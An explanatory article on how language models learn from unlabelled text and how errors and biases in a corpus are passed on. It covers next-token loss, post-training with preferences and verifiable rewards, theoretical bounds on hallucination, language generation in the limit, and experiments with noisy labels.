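# Training language models without ground-truth labels: how open-ended answers are judged and how dataset faults are inherited

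## How learning from labelled answers differs from predicting the next token

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for every word that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers make a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, until the predictions fit a very large body of existing writing. They then train it to answer questions and follow instructions.

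In most earlier machine learning, developers gathered examples, attached the right answer to each one, and trained a program to reproduce those answers. A label is an answer that a person or a checking procedure attaches to a training example. Ground truth is a stricter term for an answer that people accept as correct independently of the model, so that they can check an output against it. The text that language models first learn from comes with neither, since nobody has marked which sentences on the web are true or which jokes are good. Many of the things people now ask of these models, such as a wedding toast or advice about a difficult colleague, have no single right answer. This raises the questions of what a model picks up from the mistakes and prejudices in its text, and how anyone can tell whether a toast is good. The answer to both depends on what training compares the model's output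 with.

### Learning from labels

A spam filter is the usual example of supervised learning, which is learning from labelled examples. Each example is an email that a person has read and labelled "spam" or "not spam". Given an email, the program, called a classifier, outputs two probabilities that add up to one, such as 0.8 for spam and 0.2 for not spam.

Training uses a number called the loss to measure how badly a prediction missed. Classifiers commonly use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the label. If the classifier gave "spam" a probability of 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 when the label is "spam" and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 when it is "not spam". The loss is zero if the classifier gave the label a probability of 1. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, a procedure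 called gradient descent, and moves on to more emails.

To test whether the classifier has learned anything general, the developer holds back some labelled emails from training, runs the finished classifier on them, and counts how often its more probable class matches the label. If 960 out of 1,000 match, the accuracy is 96%. Much of the appeal of this test is that two people using the same emails and classifier will get the same figure.

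Labels have limits even in this simple setting. People mislabel some emails, and when a mislabelled email is in the held-out set, a classifier that sorts it correctly is marked wrong. Labels also cannot help an algorithm learn a pattern that does not exist. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short article for general readers, gives the example of pet photographs. An algorithm can learn to sort photos reliably from millions of examples labelled "cat" or "dog". If the same photos are labelled with each pet's birthday instead, the algorithm will always make errors, however advanced it is, because birthdays are essentially random.

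Each label is an answer to a definite question about an example, such as "is this spam?", though the answer may be wrong. The classifier then has to answer the same question.

### Predicting the next token

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, uses no such questions. It works on tokens, which are common whole words and pieces of rarer ones, from a fixed vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the procedure with the opening "So long and thanks for". The model reads these tokens and scores every token in its vocabulary. To keep the example small, they allow only four candidates, with scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing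 each result by their total. Here that gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

Now the training program looks up which token really does come next in the document. In general form the loss is

loss = −Σ y(w) ln p(w), summed over every token w in the vocabulary,

where p(w) is the model's probability for w, and y(w) is 1 for the token that comes next in the document and 0 for all others. Every term with a zero drops out, so what remains is −ln p(next token). If the document continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44 = 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08 = 2.53. The program averages this over all positions in a batch of text, works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the average, and moves every weight slightly the helpful way. Then it takes the next batch.

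During training, the model predicts each token from the document's real preceding text, never from its own guesses, a practice called teacher forcing. If the model puts most of its probability on "the" where the document has "all", it still makes the next prediction from "So long and thanks for all". The model's earlier choices, including bad ones, become part of the input only when it later generates its own text.

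For a whole corpus, *corpus* being the field's word for a body of text, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, gives the objective as

J(θ) = E [ Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ], with x drawn from the corpus.

Here θ stands for the model's weights, xₜ for the token at position t, and E for the average over documents. Maximising J is the same as minimising the loss. Every symbol in the formula refers to the model or the corpus, not to the things the corpus is about, such as Australia or professors.

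Next-token prediction has a target, so in that sense it is supervised. Jurafsky and Martin call the model self-supervised because "the natural sequence of words is its own supervision" and nobody has to add labels by hand. They also write that at each step we know the correct answer, which is the next word in the corpus, and some course materials go further and call the next token the ground truth. This language is harmless within the mathematics but misleads people outside it, because "correct" means only that this document has this token at this place.

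### What the target records

Suppose a web page in the corpus contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The capital is actually Canberra. For the last word, the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6, Sydney 0.3, and all other words combined 0.1. The word on the page is Sydney, so the loss is −ln 0.3 = 1.20.

With softmax and cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to each token's score is p(w) − y(w), and the update moves the score in the opposite direction. For Sydney the slope is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, so its score goes up. For Canberra it is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, so its score goes down. A labelled dataset might instead contain the quiz question "What is the capital of Australia?" with the label "Canberra". The loss on that item is −ln 0.6 = 0.51, and the update raises Canberra's score and lowers Sydney's. A step size of 0.1 applied directly to the scores, with the rest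 of the vocabulary treated as a single token, gives the following probabilities.

| | Canberra | Sydney | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| After one step on the web page | 0.573 | 0.326 | 0.100 |
| After one step on the quiz item | 0.615 | 0.287 | 0.098 |

Real training changes the model's weights rather than adjusting scores directly. Every other prediction uses the same weights, so the effect of one sentence is usually far smaller than in this example and harder to trace. The example is meant to show the direction of the change. The model already favoured the right answer, and training on the web page made that answer less likely, through the same arithmetic that made it more likely when the model trained on the quiz item.

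Labels can be wrong too. If the quiz writer had typed "Sydney" into the answer key, training on it would also have raised the probability of Sydney. Labels and web text differ in how they were produced. The quiz writer was trying to answer a question about Australia's capital. The web page's author may have been trying to do the same and made a mistake, or may have been writing dialogue for a character who gets it wrong, or listing popular misconceptions. The loss accounts for the writer's purpose only through the preceding tokens, though these can help a good deal. After "Many people wrongly believe that the capital of Australia is", Sydney is the correct continuation, and a model that uses the word "wrongly" can distinguish this case from a plain statement of fact. When nothing in the preceding tokens signals a falsehood, the model has only the rest of the corpus to counter it, and how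 far that corrects the error is a theoretical question.

The next-token target doesn't indicate whether a continuation is true, biased or funny. Jurafsky and Martin list sentences from which a model might learn by guessing the last word. "The square root of 4 is" continues with "2", 'The author of "A Room of One's Own" is' with "Virginia Woolf", and "The professor said that" with "he". A model that meets many sentences like the last one may come to associate professors only with male pronouns. It learns all three continuations by the same procedure, and the loss doesn't treat the pronoun differently. Likewise, the targets don't distinguish feeble puns from good ones unless the surrounding text happens to record that somebody laughed.

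*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind OpenAI's article, describes a labelled version of the problem called "Is-It-Valid". Half of the training set is valid statements marked with a plus sign, such as "There are 2 D's in LADDER", and half is errors marked with a minus sign, such as "There are 3 L's in SPELL". A program that learns from this set sees examples of errors and is told that they are errors. Pretraining data has no examples labelled as errors. Pretraining is density estimation, which means fitting a probability distribution to a sample, and the sample "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". The loss counts those errors as positive examples, just as it does the valid statements.

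The loss does not measure truth, so lecture notes from MIT (2026) define a separate error rate. Write p for the distribution of the training text, q for the model's distribution, and E for the set of false statements. The loss is the average of −log q(x) over texts x drawn from p, which people wrote. The hallucination error is the probability that a text x drawn from q, which the model writes, falls in E. A model can have a hallucination error of zero and still predict text very badly. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that always outputs "I don't know", if that answer does not count as an error. A model with a low loss predicts its corpus well, including the corpus's mistakes.

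### Why developers moved to raw text

Labels have these advantages, but researchers gave them up because there were too few of them. In 2018 Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described the OpenAI model now known as GPT-1 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They started from the observation that raw text is abundant while labelled data for any particular language task is scarce. The largest labelled dataset they used had about 550,000 examples, and some of the smaller ones had a few thousand.

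"Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training" describes training a model in two steps. The first step maximised Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁), the log probability of each token u given the k tokens before it. The second maximised Σ log P(y | x₁, …, xₘ), the log probability of a human label y given an input x. The two objectives have the same form. The second step also kept the first objective, at half weight, because this helped the model generalise.

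GPT-1 was first trained on more than 7,000 unpublished books from genres including adventure, fantasy and romance, so much of the text did not report facts. The model went on to beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 labelled tests, with gains of 5.7 percentage points on questions from middle and high school reading exams and 8.9 points on choosing the right ending for a story. This is good evidence that a model can learn a great deal from text that isn't true, at least about language and how events usually follow one another. On a test of logical entailment with only 2,490 examples, however, GPT-1 scored 56%, below the 61.7% another system had reached.

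Radford and colleagues also reported two kinds of score, a practice that has lasted. For the books, they measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. Their figure of 18.4 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. On the tests, they mostly measured agreement with human labels, which were still the standard for evaluation though no longer the main training material.

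Training corpora have grown since. Jurafsky and Martin describe C4, a collection of cleaned web pages with 156 billion tokens. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook still under revision in November 2026, lists models from 2025 pretrained on 15 to 27 trillion tokens, more text than anyone could read, let alone label.

### Tasks with one answer, with a check, and with neither

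Whether labels can help depends on the task. Some tasks have one accepted answer. Lambert's example is the sum of all prime numbers below 20, which is 77. A short program can extract the final number from a model's response and compare it with 77. Factual questions, such as the capital of Australia, also have one accepted answer, but the comparison has to treat "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as the same.

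Other tasks have many correct answers but also a procedure that recognises them. Lambert gives the example of writing a computer function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, in a sequence where each number is the sum of the two before it. Programmers could write this function in countless ways. To check any version, one runs it and sees whether it returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1, and 55 for input 10, without needing a reference solution. Lambert belonged to the group that named the training method built on such checks. He recounts that they first planned to call it "reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards", but chose "verifiable rewards" because programming tasks often have only a check, with no single ground-truth answer to compare with. Such checks can miss errors on untested inputs. A function that only stored the three values above would pass, but would fail on input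 11.

Open-ended tasks have many acceptable answers, and no procedure decides which is best. In February 2025 Lambert asked two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. He prints both poems and asks which is better, and how one would tell. He contrasts this with the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer and many wrong ones. Jokes, essays and personal advice are also open-ended, and so, to a large extent, are explanations. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative one gives up. An economist could check the explanation for errors, but whether it is clear and helpful depends on the reader.

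Real requests often mix checkable and open-ended qualities. In an example from Lambert, the user asks for a poem about goldfish in which every sentence begins with the letter g. A program can check the first letters but can't judge the quality of the poem. Similarly, a reader can look up the dates in an essay on Australian history but can only find its argument more or less persuasive. It is therefore safer to classify particular qualities of an answer as checkable or open-ended than to classify whole prompts. When someone reports that a model does well on writing, it helps to know which of those qualities they scored.

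Pretraining ignores all of these distinctions. Sums, programs and limericks enter the corpus together, and each contributes a sequence of next tokens.

### Where labels come back in

A base model, which has only been through pretraining, is fluent but not much use as an assistant. Lambert gave one, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a presidential order and various calendar facts, as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. This further training, called post-training, uses labels again. Developers combine three kinds of post-training, and a label means something different in each.

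Developers usually begin by collecting prompts with written responses, called demonstrations, which serve as the labels. They train the model on these with the same next-token loss as before, but count only the tokens of the response. For the sum of the primes, a demonstration can be the right answer. For a goldfish poem, it is one of an unlimited number of acceptable poems, yet the loss still penalises the model for any probability it puts on a different opening word. Demonstrations can come from people or from other models. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training in 2022 set the pattern, used roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million, mostly generated by other models, including GPT-4o. Those older models learned from raw text, so a fault in their corpus can reach the newer model through the demonstrations, even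 if the newer model's own corpus doesn't contain it.

Training on open-ended tasks usually relies on preference labels. A judge sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better, and the label records the choice. In the standard method, a second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score new responses, which the judge need not see, and those scores then steer the training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, uses a stage of this kind for what it calls open-ended quality, "where no deterministic verifier exists". Every reward in that stage came from a reward model that others had already published, with no new human labels. Lambert cautions that the chosen answer in a comparison is often not correct. The judge only found it better than the alternative, and in some comparisons every response is wrong.

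Training with verifiable rewards is the method closest to training the spam filter. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the attempt, and the result becomes the training signal. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers chose this method over human preferences because every prompt in their reinforcement-learning data had an unambiguous programmatic check. This let them avoid a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". The method only works for tasks that come with checks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, notes that developers who work on verifiable problems often skip preference training. Models trained without it have had no stage in which anyone compared their open-ended answers, such as jokes.

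Reinforcement learning, whether from preferences or from checks, also changes which texts the objective averages over. *Controllable AI* (2026) states the objective as maximizing E[R(x)], where R is the reward and x is a text the model itself produced. In pretraining, x came from the corpus. A response the model never produces can therefore earn no reward, and *What Broke & Why* concludes that reinforcement learning can only reshape attempts the model already makes. If that is right, the corpus still strongly influences the finished model, because it largely determines which attempts are available to reinforce.

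Researchers disagree about how far pretraining determines what later training can achieve. *Controllable AI* describes training on example answers as mostly drawing out and formatting abilities that the model gained in pretraining. Lambert has argued for a similar view, citing a small open model, OLMoE, whose average score on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its makers revised only the post-training. This shows that a base model can be capable of much more than its first release reveals, though some of the gain may have come from abilities added by new training data. Lambert now thinks the view will probably hold only for lighter post-training. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made verifiable rewards popular in early 2025, took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the 2.8 million hours used to pretrain its base model. Developers have raised that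 share considerably since.

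## What theory says about a model fitted to text

A web page that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia moves a model slightly towards Sydney, and other pages move it back towards Canberra. To see where the model settles, suppose that 100 documents contain the words "The capital of Australia is". Canberra comes next in 80 of them and Sydney in 20, and nothing earlier in any document hints at which it will be. If the model gives Canberra a probability of q and Sydney the remaining 1 − q, its average loss over the 100 documents is

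L(q) = −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q).

The slope of this curve, −0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q), is zero when 0.8(1 − q) = 0.2q, so q = 0.8. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so this is its only minimum. The loss there is 0.500, compared with 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.929 at q = 0.99. A model that was 99% sure of the right answer would have a higher loss than one that split its probability evenly between the two cities.

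With any number of continuations, the loss is also lowest when the model assigns each one a probability equal to its share of the text. The loss is the entropy of the text plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Entropy measures how unpredictable the text is, and training cannot change it. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the text's, and is zero only when they match. In this example the entropy is 0.500, and the model can reach that loss only if it assigns Sydney a probability of 20%.

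This minimum applies separately to each kind of context the model can distinguish. Suppose that 50 of the documents are encyclopedia articles, all correct, and 50 are forum posts, of which 30 are correct. The best probability for Canberra is then 1 after the opening of an encyclopedia article and 0.6 after the opening of a forum post. The model's error rate depends on which kind of page the user's question resembles.

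### Choosing an output from the probabilities

Decoding turns a model's probabilities into text. Sampling picks each answer in proportion to its probability, so the model with q = 0.8 names Sydney one time in five. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely answer, so the same model always names Canberra. Many systems choose something between the two by setting a temperature, T. They raise every probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to one. Any T below 1 shifts probability towards the more likely answers.

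The error rates are very different when the proportions in the text are reversed, as they might be for a popular misconception.

| Decoding | Errors when 80% of the text is right | Errors when 20% of the text is right |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 20% | 80% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 6% | 94% |
| Always the likeliest answer | 0% | 100% |

Decoding can therefore shrink a dataset fault or magnify it, depending on whether the fault is in the minority. The same is true of bias. If "he" follows "The professor said that" in 80% of cases and "she" in the rest, sampling reproduces that imbalance, while greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word, writes "he" every time. Greedy decoding would also write the same wedding toast for every couple, even though a toast has no single right answer.

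The most likely sentence can also differ from the most likely answer. Suppose the 80 correct documents are split evenly among five phrasings, while the 20 wrong ones all use the same sentence. Each correct phrasing then appears in only 16 documents, so the most likely sentence is a wrong one, although the right answer is four times as common.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained small models on invented biographies and scored them in two ways. They checked the most likely completion of prompts such as a name followed by "birthday is", and they also let the models write biographies without a prompt and counted the false ones. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times late in training cut false statements in free writing by about 40%, but errors in the most likely completions stayed near their earlier level. A model's score on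 one measure is therefore a poor guide to its score on the other. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of decoding, because the two measures also differed in whether the model had a prompt.

### Errors from text that contains none

In these examples the model's errors came from its documents, but a model trained on a corpus without errors will generally make errors too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which *Nature* published in April 2026. Kalai and colleagues had made the same argument in a September 2025 preprint.

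The analysis divides a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. As in the previous section, p is the source of the training text, q is the model's distribution, and the error rate, err, is the probability that a text sampled from q is in E. The corpus is a finite sample from p, which gives errors zero probability.

A model that always answers "I don't know" has an error rate of zero, and so does one that repeats training documents word for word. A proof that models make errors therefore has to use the fact that training fits them to the text.

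The proof returns to the Is-It-Valid problem. Half of the test items are valid texts that come from p, and half are errors, all equally likely. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test: it accepts a text as valid if its probability for that text is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of test items that this classifier gets wrong, then

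err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is low when valid texts follow a pattern the model has learned, as correct spelling does. It approaches one half when nothing distinguishes the valid texts from the errors. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model produces texts with a model probability above the threshold 1/|E| and how often those texts occur in p.

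The proof counts errors above and below the threshold separately. The classifier wrongly accepts each error above the threshold. Each such error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test items, because errors fill half of the test in equal shares, but the model produces it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. The model's error rate above the threshold is therefore at least twice the classifier's.

In the set B of texts below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts, which it rejects. Valid texts make up half of the test, so these mistakes make up p(B)/2 of it, and doubling that gives p(B). The model gives B a total probability of at least p(B) − δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, is probability given to errors. Adding the results for the two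 sides of the threshold gives the theorem.

Suppose, for example, that the corpus never mentions a certain person's birthday, and that p always gives the true date. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.5%. The table applies the theorem to three possible models.

| Model's answer | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual errors |
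|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 365 dates, with equal probability | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always "I don't know" | 1 | None | 0% |
| Always the same wrong date | 1 | None | 100% |

The model that spreads its probability evenly gives each date 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. As a classifier it rejects every date, including the right one, so err_iiv is one half and the bound is close to 100%. For the other two models, δ is so large that the bound falls below zero and doesn't constrain their error rates. A model needs a large δ to avoid errors on such facts, but a large δ doesn't guarantee fewer errors.

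### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Kalai and colleagues treat δ as a measure of miscalibration. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. The condition on δ is weaker because it compares frequencies at only one threshold.

Their argument that δ should be small uses the training loss. Suppose one multiplies the model's probability for every text above the threshold by s, then rescales all probabilities to add up to one. At s = 1, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of the loss with respect to s is the model's probability for those texts minus their probability in p, and the size of that slope is δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, so further training could improve the model. The argument requires a model flexible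 enough to approximate this rescaling. It works the same way as the derivation for Canberra, where any q other than 0.8 could be changed to lower the loss.

As evidence from a large model, Kalai and colleagues reprint two charts that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning. The theory would predict this, but the evidence is indirect because the charts cover the probabilities of the letters A to D, whereas δ concerns the probabilities of whole texts. GPT-4 is also an old model now.

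### Facts that appear once

The theorem yields a forecast when combined with an estimate of how much the corpus leaves out. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. This estimate is the share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once, and it approximates the probability that the next observation will be something new.

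Suppose that ten death notices mention Ana four times, Ben three times, and Carl, Dora and Eva once each. Three of the ten notices carry a name that appears only once, so the estimated chance that the next notice names somebody new is 30%. The reasoning is that if one notice were removed at random, its name would be missing from the other nine only if it was Carl, Dora or Eva, which happens three times in ten.

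Kalai and Vempala applied this to arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule or pattern. Their example is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich, where, when and why. They proved that a model's hallucination rate on such facts is at least the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, minus miscalibration and two terms that are usually small. This early version of the result did not cover prompts or the answer "I don't know".

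Kalai and colleagues added both. In their setting, each prompt has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of all the others, and the training text may sometimes decline to answer. With N training examples, the singleton rate sr is the number of prompts that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

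where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. They illustrate it with birthdays: if 20% of the birthday facts in the corpus appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. "About" covers the correction terms. With a billion examples and δ = 0, the formula gives 18.9%. With a million it gives only 7.7%, because the term with √N in it shrinks slowly.

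The errors concern birthdays that never appeared in the training data. Those that appeared once, which a model may have memorised, are used to estimate how common the unseen ones are. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves the link by treating the missing answers as if they were picked at random after training, since training reveals nothing about them. Whatever the model's probabilities are, the classifier then misclassifies these items half the time on average. The main theorem multiplies the misclassification rate by 2, so these items count in full towards its lower bound on the model's errors.

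Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above this lower bound, so the bound could not be much higher. The model memorises every answer in its training data. For other prompts, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random.

Miao and Kearns tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate could stay below the share of single-appearance facts because miscalibration rose too. Hallucination also rose with that share in four small transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots.

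Deliberate miscalibration had less consistent effects. Repeating some examples late in training reduced hallucination in the two T5 models but increased it in the two GPT-2 models. The GPT-2 models improved by 8–10% when the repetition came early. The experiments support the general relationship between one-offs and errors, but they don't establish a method for large models. Developers routinely remove duplicates from a corpus, and the results suggest that this could increase errors, since it turns some repeated facts into one-offs.

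The singleton bound doesn't explain some well-known errors. Language models have often invented books and articles, yet most real publications appear many times online, in reference lists, library catalogues and authors' CVs, so the share that appear only once should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may represent such facts poorly even when the corpus contains them. The main theorem covers this case, because a poor model also has a high misclassification rate.

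Their simplest example is the trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", its only input is "out of", so it can't predict "her mind" for one and "his mind" for the other. If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. In a more recent example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, which wrote out the letters one by one before answering, correctly counted one.

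### How far the result reaches

The theorem assumes error-free text, prompts from the same source as the training examples, and a clear line between valid and invalid. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors in real conditions, because false documents and unfamiliar questions add to them. That is plausible, but they don't prove it. They mention that models copy falsehoods from their corpora but don't analyze this formally. Experiments are needed to find out how models handle text that contradicts itself.

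The assumption that facts are arbitrary has the opposite effect, because real facts often follow patterns, and a model that learns the patterns can answer correctly about cases it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala note that a model might hallucinate less about people whose lunches are predictable. They also find no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. The 20% figure for birthdays shouldn't be applied to history or medicine without knowing how much of each subject can't be inferred from the rest.

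The bound also assumes that the output is sampled. Greedy decoding produces a different distribution, usually with a much larger δ. For an unknown birthday, picking the likeliest date doesn't help, because all 365 are equally likely and 364 are wrong. Picking the likeliest answer could help if the model can also answer "I don't know". Suppose the source gives a date 99% of the time and says "I don't know" otherwise. A calibrated model then assigns a probability of 1% to "I don't know" and about 0.27% to each date, so the likeliest complete answer is "I don't know". But language models choose one token at a time. If dates begin with the month, the probability of starting with January is about 8.4%, well above the 1% for the first word of "I don't know". Greedy decoding therefore picks a month and almost always ends up with a wrong date.

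Kalai and colleagues say that errors are inevitable only for base models, though several writers have concluded from results of this kind that hallucination is inevitable in general. As a counterexample, they describe a program that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program never hallucinates. This is consistent with the theorem because the program is badly calibrated as a model of text. Post-training can move a language model toward this behaviour, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common scoring rules discourage it by giving no credit for "I don't know".

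The counterexample settles the logical point, but it gives little evidence about whether a model can be as broadly useful as current assistants and still decline every question it would otherwise get wrong. To do that, the model would have to detect which questions it can't answer correctly.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether calibration was the real cause of hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework. They define innovation as the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. In that framework, all the training statements are true, so a model that hallucinates must innovate. Das and Srivastava proved that a model that innovates almost always hallucinates too, whether or not it is calibrated. If unseen statements outnumber the possible facts by 1,000 to one, then with 95% probability at least 98% of the model's innovation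 falls on false statements.

This conclusion is stronger than the original, but it depends heavily on the framework's assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Because facts are so rare among the possible statements, any new statement is then almost certainly false. The assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but clearly wrong for sums, which is why Kalai and Vempala exclude such rule-governed facts from the framework. Das and Srivastava themselves point out that the framework has no notion of truth based on meaning, since it counts any statement the source can produce as a fact.

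They also ran a test that relaxed this assumption, using simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. Human and AI judges decided whether each new text could pass as a review, and the share of texts that failed rose and fell closely with the innovation rate. The test provides little evidence about factual errors in chatbots, because the models were far simpler than current ones and a text can pass as a review without being true.

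### Avoiding errors and keeping variety

A separate line of theory studies whether a model can avoid invalid output and still cover the full range of valid output. A model that repeats one true sentence makes no errors, but it is useless for writing toasts. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) sets this up as a game. An adversary secretly picks a language, meaning any infinite set of strings, from a known list that may be infinite. It then reveals the strings one by one, in any order, eventually including every one. After each string, the learner must produce a new one, and it gets no feedback on whether it was right. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the language.

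Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 showed that a learner in this position often can't work out which language the adversary picked. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still always learn to produce valid strings. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises their method. The learner keeps a sequence of candidate languages that fit everything seen so far, each contained in the one before, and generates strings from a late one. Once the true language is in the sequence, every later candidate lies inside it and so contains only valid strings.

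Whole numbers can stand in for strings. After seeing 8, 16 and 24, the learner might consider four candidate languages: all whole numbers, the even numbers, the multiples of 4 and the multiples of 8. It can safely offer 32, which belongs to all four. But if the true language is the even numbers, a learner that keeps to the multiples of 8 leaves out 2, 6 and many others. When 2 appears, it can drop the two narrowest candidates, but an infinite list of candidates may always contain another narrow one that fits. The method keeps its output valid by giving up variety, a failure that machine-learning researchers call mode collapse.

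Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable for a large class of generators, including any that write one token at a time. It arises for every list of languages on which Gold and Angluin's identification problem is unsolvable, which covers most lists of interest. The proof is by contradiction. For a token-by-token generator, one can compute whether it could ever produce a given string. If the generator eventually produced all the unseen valid strings and no invalid ones, a learner could use this computation to test which strings belong to the language, and so identify the language, which is impossible for these lists.

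These theorems use a much stricter standard than an error rate. A model fails if it gives even a tiny probability to one invalid string or leaves out one valid string. As Kalai and Vempala observe, language models usually give every string some probability above zero, so in practice what matters is how much probability they give to errors. A learner can also succeed partially. Kalavasis and colleagues cite later work by Kleinberg and Wei, who designed one that eventually makes no errors and still covers a substantial fraction of the language. Toasts and jokes are also harder to fit into this theory because nobody has defined the set of valid strings.

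Kalavasis and colleagues show that a learner can achieve both validity and full variety if it also sees strings marked as invalid. This holds for any countable collection of languages. Pretraining text has no such marks, but post-training can supply them through failed checks and rejected answers. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as a theoretical reason for using human feedback.

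## Experiments with false statements in the training text

The theorems about hallucination assume error-free training text. Researchers study the effect of errors by planting mistakes of a known kind and number in the training data and measuring which ones the model reproduces. Earlier experiments with labelled images show why the kind of mistake can matter more than the number.

### Wrong labels

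In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained image classifiers on data with far more wrong labels than right ones. In one experiment on handwritten digits, each image appeared once with its correct label and 100 times with a label picked at random. The best network still classified 91% of the test images correctly.

Random picks among ten digits are right one time in ten, so an image of a 7 is labeled 7 about 11 times out of 101 and labeled as each other digit about 10 times. The loss is lowest when the classifier gives 7 a probability of 10.9% and every other digit 9.9%. Since a classifier outputs its most probable class, a lead of one percentage point is enough for it to answer correctly. A language model that sampled from the same probabilities would be wrong 89% of the time.

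The networks needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50. Rolnick and colleagues also tested noise in which some wrong labels were more common than others. With 20 noisy labels per correct one, accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one.

A trained classifier can also help people find wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten popular test sets this way. They flagged items for which a classifier gave another class a much higher probability than the labeled one, then showed flagged items to five crowd workers each. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. On average, 3.3%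 of all labels were wrong, and about 6% were wrong in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. These are lower bounds, because nobody checked the items that the classifier didn't flag.

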